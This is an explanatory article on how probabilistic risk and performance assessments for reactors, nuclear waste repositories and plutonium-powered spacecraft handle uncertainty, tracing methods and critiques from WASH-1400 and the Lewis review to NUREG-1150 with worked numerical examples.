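# Treating uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear waste repositories and space missions

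## What probabilistic risk and performance assessments calculate

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for judging the safety of complex systems that rarely fail. The analyst lists what can go wrong, estimates how likely each case is and works out the consequences. Nuclear engineers developed the method for power reactors, and it later spread to other hazardous technologies, including spacecraft that carry plutonium. Analysts call it performance assessment when they apply it to an underground repository for radioactive waste, over periods of thousands to a million years. Regulators use the results, usually alongside other evidence, to decide whether a project may go ahead.

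Engineers cannot fully test a repository or a plutonium-carrying spacecraft. For a repository, they can corrode samples of a waste container for some years, heat a stretch of tunnel and measure the groundwater, but the period that matters is far longer. *Methods for uncertainty analysis* (Becker, Grupa and Wolf, 2013), a report for the Dutch disposal programme, gives one million years as the usual period, because by then the hazard of high-level waste has fallen to natural levels or below. Some spacecraft generate electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium-238. Engineers can burn the plutonium container or drop it on concrete, but they cannot stage every possible explosion and re-entry with real hardware, and each mission flies only once.

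The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks for a "reasonable expectation" that Yucca Mountain, the proposed repository in Nevada, will meet its long-term objectives. According to the NRC's *§ 63.101 Purpose and nature of findings*, proof of this is "not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word". The NRC accepts complex predictive models based on limited field and laboratory data, on natural analogues (places where similar processes have already run for a very long time) and on expert judgement. It also warns applicants against leaving out an important parameter just because it is hard to quantify.

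Becker and colleagues add that a performance assessment aims to support a statement about safety, not to predict what will happen underground. An uncertainty therefore does not matter if it changes the details of the system's behaviour but not its safety. However, nobody will be able to compare the calculation with the outcome, so its value depends heavily on how the analysts handled what they did not know.

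### The risk triplet

The definition of risk that the NRC and much of the field use comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, in their account, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each line of the answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, meaning one possible course of events, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage it does. The risk is the whole set:

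R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Many people define risk more simply, as probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick find this misleading because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) concede in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* that this definition is still common among PRA practitioners and even in some NRC documents. The product is a single number, which is easy to compare with a numerical safety goal.

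Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 report that first applied PRA comprehensively to nuclear plants, raised a harder objection. They argued that the number of possible scenarios is infinite, so any analysis covers only some of them, and they worried about accidents nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answered that the same gap affects the analysis of any alternative to building reactors, so it cannot by itself count against reactors. They also proposed adding a category, "other", for every scenario missing from the list and estimating its frequency with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The evidence is that no such scenario has yet occurred, since analysts would have listed any that had.

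If unlisted accidents occur at random with an average frequency of φ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). With 1,000 years of combined operating experience and φ equal to 1 in 100, the chance of a clean record would be about 1 in 22,000, so such a record all but rules out surprises that frequent. If φ were 1 in 100,000, the chance would be 99%, so the record provides almost no evidence against surprises that rare, and the analyst's initial probability for them barely changes. For a repository, whose dangerous period lies thousands of years ahead, the figure for "other" would come almost entirely from judgement.

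### Trees and curves

In this field the damage is usually a radiation dose to people. The dose, measured in sieverts (Sv), is the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue, weighted for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs. American documents often use an older unit, the rem. One sievert equals 100 rem, so one millisievert (mSv) equals 100 millirem. Natural background radiation from radon, rocks, food and cosmic rays gives the average person about 2.4 mSv a year worldwide, and about 3.1 mSv (310 millirem) in the United States.

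Analysts often find their scenarios with an event tree, which starts from one initiating event and branches at each question about what happens next. In an imaginary launch, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, the rocket has a 1 in 50 chance of an accident near the pad. In an accident, the plutonium container holds in 90% of cases, cracks in 9% and breaks open in 1%. The wind blows out to sea 80% of the time and towards a town 20% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that scenario. For an accident in which the container cracks and the wind blows towards the town, that is 0.02 × 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.00036. The table orders the paths by the dose to the most exposed resident.

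| Scenario | Probability | Dose (mSv) | Probability of this dose or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accident, or container holds | 0.99800 | 0 | 1 |
| Container cracks, wind to sea | 0.00144 | 0.1 | 0.00200 |
| Container breaks open, wind to sea | 0.00016 | 1 | 0.00056 |
| Container cracks, wind to town | 0.00036 | 2 | 0.00040 |
| Container breaks open, wind to town | 0.00004 | 20 | 0.00004 |

The first three columns are a set of triplets. The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom. Plotting it against dose gives the exceedance curve, or complementary cumulative distribution function (CCDF), which shows the probability that the consequence is larger than each possible value. Here the probability of a dose above 1.5 mSv is 0.0004, and of a dose above 10 mSv, 0.00004. The curve is a staircase because the tree has only a few paths. Kaplan and Garrick treat such a staircase as an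 approximation to a smooth curve, since a scenario like "container cracks" covers cracks of every size.

Averaging the doses over all the paths gives an expected dose of 0.0018 mSv, less than a thousandth of a year's background radiation. The expected dose is the average over possible future events for one set of inputs. It would be the same if every launch gave the resident exactly 0.0018 mSv, so Kaplan and Garrick insist that the risk is the curve and that its mean leaves out too much.

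Analysts often estimate the branch probabilities for equipment failures with a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works down to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, each with a 0.01 chance of failing when needed. If one pump is enough, the system fails only when both do (an AND gate), and the probability is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, provided the pumps fail independently. If both pumps draw on a power supply that fails with probability 0.001, the total rises to about 0.0011, nearly all of it from the shared supply. If cooling needs both pumps, the system fails when either does (an OR gate). The probability is then 0.0199 even if the power supply never fails, about 200 times the 0.0001 above.

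A repository changes slowly, and few of the important changes are yes-or-no events. Repository analysts start from a checklist of features, events and processes (FEPs), such as a fault in the rock, an earthquake or the corrosion of the containers. They combine the relevant items into scenarios and use computer models to calculate the radiation dose in each one.

The probabilities in either kind of analysis are themselves uncertain. To account for this, Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, the result of repeated trials (even imaginary ones), from probability, a degree of belief. An analyst who is unsure how often this rocket fails can assign probabilities to several possible frequencies. In the imaginary launch, the chance of 2 mSv or more is 0.0001 if the accident frequency is 1 in 200, and 0.001 if it is 1 in 20. Each frequency gives its own exceedance curve, so the full result is a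 family of curves. Helton (1994), in *Treatment of Uncertainty in Performance Assessments for Complex Systems*, applied this scheme to repositories, where analysts compute the family with two loops, one over chance events and one over uncertain inputs.

### Kinds of uncertainty

Repository analysts commonly sort uncertainty by the place where it enters the calculation. Hansen (2009), in *Treatment of Model Uncertainty*, a talk from Sandia National Laboratories, illustrates the three classes with a volcanic eruption at Yucca Mountain:

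- Scenario uncertainty is not knowing which future events will occur, or whether the list of possible events is complete. Whether magma will reach the repository belongs here.
- Model uncertainty is not knowing which description of a process is right, or how wrong the chosen one is. Hansen's example is the effect of magma on the engineered barriers.
- Parameter uncertainty is not knowing the right value for an input to a model, such as the solubility of uranium in water that seeps through the cooled magma.

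Parameter uncertainty is the easiest kind to include in the calculation. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, runs the model many times with different values and looks at the spread of the results. Choosing the distributions is hard because many inputs have few measurements. Becker and colleagues warn that distributions that are too narrow make the safety statement look more reliable than it is, and that distributions that are far too wide make the result nearly meaningless.

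Model uncertainty is hard to treat this way. Becker and colleagues observe that a model may pass a test under some conditions without anyone learning how wrong it could be under others, and people tend to forget this problem once their model gives plausible results. Hansen proposes recognising a model uncertainty only where someone has identified an alternative assumption with at least as sound a technical basis. This limits the work, but it also means that an error shared by all the specialists would not count as an uncertainty. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) write in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* that model uncertainty is also not clearly separate from parameter uncertainty, since a new parameter value can amount to a slightly different model. One of their examples of model uncertainty is whether a system needs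 one pump or two, the choice that made a difference of a factor of 200 in the fault tree above.

Analysts can avoid some of these questions by making a conservative assumption, which is meant to overstate the harm so that they need not quantify an uncertainty. Opinions on this differ between the two fields. Becker and colleagues do not require a repository model to be realistic as long as it avoids understating the harm. For reactors, Siu and colleagues want the analysis to be realistic and leave caution to the decision-maker. Much of the disagreement comes from how the results are used. If an overstated dose still meets the limit, the overstatement does not harm the licensing decision. But a reactor operator comparing several possible improvements may spend money on the wrong one if the analysis exaggerates some risks more than others. Hansen accepts conservative assumptions in repository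 work but adds that they can hide which physical processes protect people.

The second part of scenario uncertainty, whether the list is complete, is called completeness uncertainty. Drouin and colleagues separate known gaps from unknown ones. If a plant's PRA leaves out earthquakes, for example, a rough calculation with pessimistic numbers can show whether the gap matters. Nobody can do this for an unrecognised hazard, so the NRC relies on other protections such as safety margins. In *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, Tosoni, Salo and Zio found no consensus among repository specialists on what makes a set of scenarios comprehensive.

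Analysts also classify uncertainty as aleatory or epistemic. Aleatory uncertainty is what the analyst treats as chance. *Representation of Analysis Results Involving Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Helton, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of the weather at the time of a chemical plant accident. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about a quantity that the analyst treats as fixed, such as the average permeability of a body of rock, and further research can reduce it. In the family of exceedance curves, aleatory uncertainty determines the shape of each curve, and epistemic uncertainty produces the spread between curves.

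Uncertainties in the same category of one classification can fall into different categories of the other. For a repository, the date of the next volcanic eruption and the possibility that the list of events omits a disruptive one are both scenario uncertainties, but the first is aleatory and the second epistemic. For a launch, the wind speed at lift-off and the strength of the plutonium container are both inputs to the dose calculation. Wind speed is aleatory in a safety analysis written years ahead, while container strength is epistemic because more testing would determine it more precisely.

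Whether an uncertainty comes from chance or from ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) depends on the question. The NRC's *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a set of lecture slides, uses crack growth in a weld as an example. The growth depends on local conditions such as the copper content of the metal. These vary by chance if the weld is picked at random, but someone could in principle measure them for a particular weld. Becker and colleagues describe the lifetime of a waste container in similar terms and consider it acceptable to treat every uncertainty in a repository study as epistemic.

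Keeping the two apart can still matter considerably. Suppose an analyst estimates a 1% chance that a rocket will fail. This could mean that each launch carries an independent 1% risk, or that there is a 1% chance of a design flaw that would make every launch fail. The risk for a single flight is the same either way. Over 100 flights, the chance of at least one failure is 63% in the first case and 1% in the second. Only in the second case could an inspection before the first flight remove the whole risk.

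### Mean and median

A regulator usually wants a single number to compare with a numerical limit, but the analyst has a distribution. The true value is equally likely to be above or below the median. The mean is the average of all possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The two are equal for a symmetrical distribution, but risk estimates often have a long tail of high values. Analysts often represent them with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve.

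For a lognormal quantity the gap between mean and median depends only on the width of the distribution. The 95th percentile is the value that the quantity has a 5% chance of exceeding. If r is the 95th percentile divided by the median, then

σ = ln(r) / 1.645 and mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

With r = 10, σ is 1.40 and the mean is about 2.7 times the median. With r = 100, σ is 2.80 and the mean is about 50 times the median. Siu and colleagues work through the r = 10 case for the frequency of core damage, meaning severe damage to a reactor's fuel. The median is 1 in 100,000 per year, the 95th percentile is 1 in 10,000, and the mean is 2.7 in 100,000, which is at the 76th percentile.

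Suppose that a rule limits the yearly dose to 0.1 mSv and that two repository designs both have a median estimate of 0.01 mSv. Judged by the median, both meet the limit by a factor of ten. If r is 10 for the first design, its mean is 0.027 mSv and it still passes. If r is 100 for the second, its mean is 0.5 mSv, five times the limit, even though the analyst assigns almost 80% probability to the true dose being below the limit.

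The NRC compares mean risk estimates with its guidelines for changes to reactor licences. Its staff considered adding a second test, such as the 90th percentile, but settled on the mean alone. Siu and colleagues defend the choice on practical grounds: the mean is a single number that is easy to compute, it takes some account of the tail, which the median ignores, and there are decision-theoretic reasons to use it under certain conditions. Using the mean also gives the applicant a reason to do more research, because narrowing the distribution around the same median lowers the mean.

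The drawback is that the mean can depend mostly on very unlikely values. In the example with r = 10, the top 5% of the distribution supplies about 40% of the mean; with r = 100, it supplies about 88%. Analysts can make sure that their computer runs include values from this tail, for instance by using Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into n equally probable intervals and takes one value from each. But they seldom have data from the tail, so its shape, and therefore the verdict on the second design, is largely a matter of judgement.

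## Reactor risk studies, 1975 to 1990

Until the 1970s, regulators judged reactors mainly by design rules and made little use of probabilities. A 1957 US government study put an upper limit on the damage from a large accident, but nobody at the time thought the probability of such an accident could be estimated. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *PRA Procedures Guide*, the British engineer F. R. Farmer introduced the idea of basing reactor safety on the reliability of the equipment that limits an accident's consequences in the early 1960s.

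In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began a study of the risk of reactor accidents, partly to help it advise Congress on the law governing liability for nuclear accidents. Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor, led the work. Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, a safety official at the commission, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

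The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its *Reactor Safety Study*, often cited as WASH-1400, in October 1975. The team used event trees and fault trees to analyse two plants in detail. One was a pressurised water reactor, which keeps its cooling water from boiling, and the other was a boiling water reactor, which turns the water to steam inside the reactor. The team then extended the results to 100 American reactors. They estimated the probability of a core melt, roughly what later studies call core damage, at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000).

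### How the study team set its ranges

The fault trees needed failure rates for hundreds of pumps, valves, switches and other parts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) describes how the team collected them from the armed forces, NASA, general industry and nuclear plants. Operating experience at nuclear plants was limited. Only 17 plants had operated for all of 1972, the year the team examined most closely, and about 700 reports of failures and anomalies from that year yielded 303 usable ones. The sources generally agreed only to within a factor of 10 to 100. The team accepted this because it wanted to estimate the final risk only to within about an order of magnitude.

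For each type of component, the analysts plotted the available values and laid a range over about 90% of them, giving more weight to some sources than to others. They rounded each end of the range to 1 or 3 times a power of ten. They then treated the lower end, a, as the 5th percentile of a lognormal distribution and the upper end, b, as the 95th. Two percentiles are enough to fix the whole curve:

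median = √(a × b) and σ = ln(b/a) / 3.29

For an emergency diesel generator, the range for failing to start was 0.01 to 0.1 per attempt. This gives a median of 0.032 and a mean of 0.040. The range for breaking down while running was wider, from 0.0003 to 0.03 per hour, with a median of 0.003 and a mean of 0.008.

Far more data exist now. NRC slides list 214 failures in 75,452 demands on diesel generators across the American industry, a rate of 0.0028, which is below the lower end of the 1975 range for failing to start. This shows that a 90% range drawn by eye around old data can be a poor guide to later performance, but not that the range was wrong in 1975, because forty years of changes to equipment and maintenance could account for much of the gap.

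The team used random sampling, or Monte Carlo sampling, to carry the ranges through the fault trees. In each run, a computer draws one value for each failure rate and calculates the probability of system failure. The spread of these probabilities over many runs shows the uncertainty in the estimate.

Analysts cannot get the same result by combining the upper ends of all the ranges. Suppose a system fails only if two components both fail, and each failure probability has a 95th percentile 10 times its median. Multiplying the two upper values gives 100 times the median for the system. But if the two uncertainties are independent, the chance that both true values lie above their 95th percentiles is only 1 in 400, and the 95th percentile of the product is about 26 times its median.

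The team said its distributions could describe either how failure rates vary among the 100 plants or the analysts' uncertainty about a rate. The choice matters for the whole fleet but not for a single plant, as with the rocket that might have a design flaw. If all the plants share one unknown rate, that rate could be high for all of them.

### The geometric-mean rule for shared failures

Spare pumps and valves give much less protection if a single cause, such as the failure of a shared power supply, can disable them all. Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, take an example from the backup feedwater system of the study's pressurised water reactor. The system had three pairs of pump discharge valves, which an operator might leave closed after the monthly tests. The three tests came one after another in the same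 procedure, so an operator who forgot to reopen the first pair could easily forget the others.

The study team had hardly any data on shared failures, so it started from limits. Suppose that two components each fail with probability p. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is p². If one never fails without the other, it is p. The team assumed that the true value followed a lognormal distribution placed symmetrically between these limits and used its median, which is their geometric mean:

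√(p² × p) = p^1.5

With p = 0.001, the probability of joint failure lies between 0.000001, if failures are independent, and 0.001, if they are completely dependent. The rule gives about 0.00003, roughly 30 times the lower bound and one thirtieth of the upper bound. The calculation uses no data on how often components fail together.

*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), written by a group the NRC had appointed, heavily criticized the rule. Its main example was the failure of three neighbouring control rods in the boiling water reactor. One rod fails with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is one in a trillion, which the study team used as its lower limit. For the upper limit, the team assumed that 1% of single-rod failures would involve all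 three rods, which gives one in a million. The geometric mean of the two limits is one in a billion.

Lewis and colleagues thought the lower limit was absurd and saw no reason why the true value should lie symmetrically between the two limits. They wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind", because if the team had chosen a normal distribution instead of a lognormal one, its answer would have been the ordinary average of the limits, 500 times as high.

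The problem gets worse as the number of spares grows, because the lower limit falls and lowers the geometric mean. An alternative, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fixed fraction β of a component's failures come from a cause that also disables its spares. Karl Fleming had developed it for gas-cooled reactors. Samanta and Mitra report values of β between 0.1 and 0.2 for six types of component. The table compares the methods for p = 0.001 and β = 0.1.

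| Components that must all fail | Independent failures | Geometric-mean rule | Beta-factor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.00003 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000003 | 0.0001 |

The methods differ by a factor of three for two components and by a factor of about 3,000 for four. Samanta and Mitra note that users of the beta-factor model counted a failure of two components out of three the same as a failure of all three, which can overstate the risk for larger groups. The model is still based on some record of real failures.

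The rule probably did less damage to the final result than the control-rod example suggests. Lewis and colleagues say that it drew so much criticism because it was mathematically well defined, not because it mattered more than the study's other assumptions. They also report a check by NRC staff on the scram system, which shuts the reactor down by inserting the control rods. A test at a US-designed reactor in Germany had found the system inoperable, the only such failure in 659 reactor-years, which gives a rate of about 0.0015 per year. With monthly tests, a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance of finding the system broken when needed is about 0.0015 × 2/52, or 0.00006. That was four to five times the study's estimate, a real discrepancy but far smaller than a factor of 500.

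### The Lewis review and the NRC's response

The NRC had set up the review group in 1977, after Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the seven-member group, which included earlier critics and defenders of the study.

The group approved of event trees and fault trees and wanted the NRC to use them more. It could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was certain that the error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated". It considered the factor of five on the core-melt estimate too small but did not offer a replacement. Lewis later said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that Rasmussen probably agreed about the uncertainty.

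One reason for the verdict was that data were scarce for many components, and the team had sometimes derived a whole distribution from a few points. The team also left some uncertainties out of its result. It used the geometric-mean rule to reduce the enormous range for the control rods to one number, and did not carry the full range through the calculation. It did the same with some of the ways the containment, the building meant to hold in radioactive material, could fail. It also added no uncertainty when it extended its findings from two reactors to 98 others. The boiling water reactor it had studied, for example, had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated probability of one kind of core melt by a factor of ten, but many other reactors did not have this device in 1975.

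The group defended the study on other points. Some of the lognormal curves fitted the data badly, but the group did not expect this to cause errors larger than a factor of two or three. It also accepted subjective probabilities from people with relevant experience, and pointed out that betting odds on racehorses agree remarkably well with the results over time. It worried more about events that nobody had experience with, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel.

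Another complaint was that the study reported medians, which some readers mistook for means. The group blamed the study's explanation rather than its statistics. The difference between the median and the mean was modest in this case. For a lognormal distribution with a factor of five between the median and the 95th percentile, the mean is 1.6 times the median, so a median of 1 in 20,000 corresponds to a mean of about 1 in 12,000.

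The group found errors in both directions. The study made the risk look too high by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as they had done in 1975 when a fire disabled safety equipment at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Its treatment of shared failures probably made the risk look too low. The group was also unconvinced by the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

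The members disagreed about completeness, though all accepted that the practical test was whether the missing accident sequences added much to the total risk. Some thought that unlisted sequences could multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Frank von Hippel, a physicist in the group, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the probability of a core melt was far below the limit set by operating experience. That limit was weak because the largest commercial reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. If the true rate had been ten times the study's estimate, the chance of no core melts in that time would still have been 86%.

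The NRC replied in January 1979 with a policy statement, which its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The Commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. This was a large retreat from its 1975 press release, in which it had announced that a person living near a nuclear plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

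The Commission did not reject the method, however. It supported wider use of PRA, within limits that it set out for its staff:

- Staff could use PRA to rank accident sequences or compare designs, if a lack of data did not invalidate the comparison.
- They could not estimate absolute failure probabilities for a subsystem without adequate data and either a quantified uncertainty or a conservative analysis.
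- They could not make the study's event probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision.
- If they compared nuclear risks with other risks, they had to state how uncertain the nuclear figures were.

These limits are sensible because an error that makes an absolute risk estimate badly wrong can leave the ranking of accident sequences largely unchanged. If an analyst overstates every failure rate by a factor of three, for example, the order may hardly change. But an error in the treatment of shared failures can change the ranking, because it affects some systems far more than others.

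The nuclear industry disputed parts of the review. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the consulting firm Science Applications defended earlier assessments by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body. The firm concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and at worst less than 4 times too low. A short article in *Nuclear Technology*, *WASH-1400* (1981), cited EPRI's view that the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly" so. That view seems inconsistent with Science Applications' finding that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The main dispute was over whether the central estimate was too pessimistic, since the industry's own figures support Lewis and colleagues on the width of the ranges.

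### Identical components share one unknown failure rate

In *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981), George Apostolakis and Stanley Kaplan identified another way analysts could understate risk. It arises even when components fail independently, though it is easy to confuse with shared failures.

Suppose a system has two identical pumps and fails only if both fail. The analyst does not know the failure probability q for this type of pump and gives it a distribution. Both pumps have the same q, so the probability that both fail is q². If the computer draws a separate value of q for each pump, it treats them as different types of pump, one of which may be more reliable than the other.

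For example, suppose there is a 90% chance that q is 0.001 and a 10% chance that the design has a flaw and q is 0.011. The mean of q is 0.002, and squaring it gives a joint failure probability of 0.000004. The correct value is the mean of q², which is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.011², or 0.000013, more than three times as high. Most of it comes from the possibility that both pumps have the flaw.

For a lognormal distribution the ratio has a simple form:

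mean of q² / (mean of q)² = e^(σ²)

If the failure probability of two identical pumps is lognormal, with a median of 0.001 and a 95th percentile 10 times the median, the standard deviation of its natural logarithm, σ, is 1.40. Drawing a separate probability for each pump gives a mean joint failure probability of 0.000007. Using one shared draw for both gives 0.00005, which is 7.1 times as high. For three identical pumps the ratio is e^(3σ²), about 360.

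The median joint failure probability is 0.000001 with either method, because a high value is as likely as a low one. The 95th percentile, however, is 26 times the median with separate draws and 100 times with a shared draw. An analyst who reports only medians could therefore miss the mistake of using separate draws, which makes the error bounds too narrow and the mean too low.

The remedy is to draw one value in each run and use it for every component of that type. This is right only for uncertainty the components share. If part of the range reflects differences between individual pumps, because some are older or had worse maintenance, that part should vary from pump to pump. Using one value for every pump would overstate the effect.

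### Latin hypercube sampling

Simple random sampling works well for fault trees, which a computer can evaluate thousands of times. It is less practical when each run uses a slow model of a melting core or of radioactive material spreading through a building. In 1979 Michael McKay, Richard Beckman and William Conover proposed Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the range of every input with far fewer runs.

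In an example with two inputs and five runs, the first input is the failure probability of a pump, which has a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.001 and a 95th percentile of 0.01. The second is the time needed to restore electric power, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 hours.

1. Divide each distribution into five slices of equal probability. For the repair time these are 0–2, 2–4, 4–6, 6–8 and 8–10 hours. For the pump, the slices run between the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles, so they have very different widths.
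2. Draw one value at random within each slice. Suppose that the pump values fall at the 12th, 31st, 50th, 74th and 93rd percentiles, which correspond to 0.00019, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.0025 and 0.0079. The repair times are 0.7, 3.5, 4.6, 6.8 and 9.1 hours.
3. Shuffle the repair times and pair them with the pump values, using each value once.
4. Run the model once for each pair.

One possible pairing is this:

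| Run | Pump slice | Pump failure probability | Repair slice | Repair time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00019 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0005 | 5 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.001 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.0025 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0079 | 4 | 6.8 |

The five results are weighted equally, so their average estimates the mean. Five plain random draws would have a 33% chance of missing the top slice of pump values, which strongly affects the mean, and a less than 4% chance of hitting all five slices. A Latin hypercube sample takes one run per slice for any number of inputs, while trying every combination of slices would take 25 runs for two inputs and almost ten million for ten.

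The shuffle can create a correlation by chance. If it puts the repair slices in the order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, weak pumps are mostly paired with slow repairs. The rank correlation, which measures how closely the two orders agree on a scale from −1 to 1, is then 0.8, and the analyst would be studying a link that does not exist. In the table above, the rank correlation is exactly zero.

Ronald Iman and William Conover published a way to control the correlations between sampled inputs in 1982. The analyst makes a separate table of random scores, with a row for each run and a column for each input, and transforms it mathematically so that its columns have the desired correlations. The analyst then rearranges the sampled values of each input to follow the rank order of its column. Only the pairing of values changes, so each input keeps its distribution. The desired correlation is usually zero, but if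 bad weather both damages pumps and delays repairs, the analyst may want to pair high pump failure rates with long repair times. For identical components with a shared failure rate, the analyst samples a single value and uses it for all of them.

The method still needs enough runs. A sample of 200 includes only ten values from the top 5% of each input, and it may miss a disaster that requires several inputs to be extreme at once. Analysts can test whether the sample is large enough by repeating the analysis with a new random sample and checking whether the result changes.

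### NUREG-1150

The NRC combined these techniques in a new study of five plants: Surry in Virginia, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, Sequoyah in Tennessee, Grand Gulf in Mississippi and Zion in Illinois. Surry and Peach Bottom were also the two plants in the Reactor Safety Study. The study, *Severe Accident Risks*, is usually called by its report number, NUREG-1150. The NRC issued a first draft in 1987, a second in 1989 and the final report in December 1990.

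The analysts calculated how often the core would be damaged, how the accident would develop, how much radioactive material would escape and what harm it would do. Failure records could inform much of the first step, but the later steps depended on physical processes that nobody had observed at full scale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Appendix C covers, among other issues, how often hydrogen from a damaged core would ignite at different concentrations in the containments at Grand Gulf and Sequoyah. The analysts had to rely on expert judgement for many questions of this kind.

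Reviewers of the 1987 draft objected strongly to how the analysts had obtained expert judgement. The analysts had consulted too few specialists from outside the national laboratories doing the work, used little formal structure and left a poor record of the reasoning behind the numbers. Readers also found it hard to tell what the published ranges meant as probabilities. Some of these criticisms repeated complaints about the Reactor Safety Study a decade earlier.

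The analysts redid the work with a formal procedure for expert elicitation:

1. They selected the issues that seemed to contribute most to the uncertainty in risk and that existing data and models could not settle.
2. They recruited seven panels of specialists from national laboratories, universities, consulting firms and the nuclear industry.
3. Experts in decision analysis trained the panels to express beliefs as probabilities and warned them about common errors, especially ranges that are too narrow.
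4. The analysts presented each issue with the available evidence and suggested how to break it into smaller questions. Panel members could choose a different breakdown.
5. The specialists studied the issue on their own, and some ran new calculations.
6. The panel met again to discuss the evidence. It did not have to agree.
7. Each specialist gave probabilities in a separate interview and explained the reasons for them.
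8. The analysts turned the answers into distributions, combined them and sent the written record back to the specialists for correction.

Breaking an issue into separate questions makes the judgements easier to give and to check. Whether burning hydrogen will rupture a containment depends on how much hydrogen has collected, whether it ignites, how far the pressure rises and how much pressure the building can withstand. A specialist may know a lot about structures but little about combustion. Separate questions also show where two people disagree.

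The analysts combined the specialists' answers by averaging their probabilities with equal weights. If three specialists put the probability that a building fails below a certain pressure at 5%, 10% and 60%, the combined figure is 25%. Repeating this at every pressure gives a complete distribution, from which the computer draws values for the Latin hypercube sample.

Averaging the specialists' distributions with equal weights preserves their disagreement. If one specialist is sure that a quantity lies between 1 and 2 and another is sure that it lies between 8 and 9, the combined distribution has two humps, with no probability between 2 and 8. But one person can dominate the mean. If three specialists give mean frequencies of 1, 2 and 60 per million years, the combined mean is 21, and 95% of it comes from the third. Equal weights avoid the awkward job of grading experts, but they give a poorly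 supported opinion the same influence as a good one.

The table gives the final core-damage results per million reactor-years. They cover accidents that begin with events such as equipment failures, broken pipes and losses of electric power, but exclude fires and earthquakes.

| Plant | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | 6.8 | 23 | 40 | 130 |
| Peach Bottom | 0.35 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 13 |
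| Sequoyah | 12 | 37 | 57 | 180 |
| Grand Gulf | 0.17 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 12 |
| Zion | 110 | 240 | 340 | 840 |

In the same units, the Reactor Safety Study's estimate was 50, with a range of 10 to 250. The new median for Surry is within that range, and the one for Peach Bottom is well below it. The means for the five plants differ by a factor of 85, which supports the complaint that two reactors could not represent a hundred. Zion's figure was high largely because several pumps depended on one cooling-water system. When the analysts accounted for changes the owner had promised, the mean fell to about 60.

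The new ranges for Surry and Zion are narrower than the old one. The 95th percentile is 19 times the 5th for Surry and 8 times for Zion, compared with 25 times in the Reactor Safety Study. But the new ranges leave out much of what had worried Lewis and colleagues, so they are not strong evidence against the claim that the old error bounds were far too narrow.

The analysts calculated the risk from fires and earthquakes only for Surry and Peach Bottom. At Peach Bottom, the mean core-damage frequency from fires was 20 per million reactor-years, more than four times the figure for all the accidents in the table. For earthquakes, the analysts used two sets of estimates of how often strong shaking would occur, one from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from EPRI. Both relied heavily on expert judgement. With the Livermore estimates, the mean core-damage frequency from earthquakes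 was 120 per million reactor-years at Surry and 77 at Peach Bottom. With the EPRI estimates, it was 25 and 3.1. The Livermore range for Peach Bottom ran from 0.05 to 270, a factor of about 5,000, and the mean was 17 times the median.

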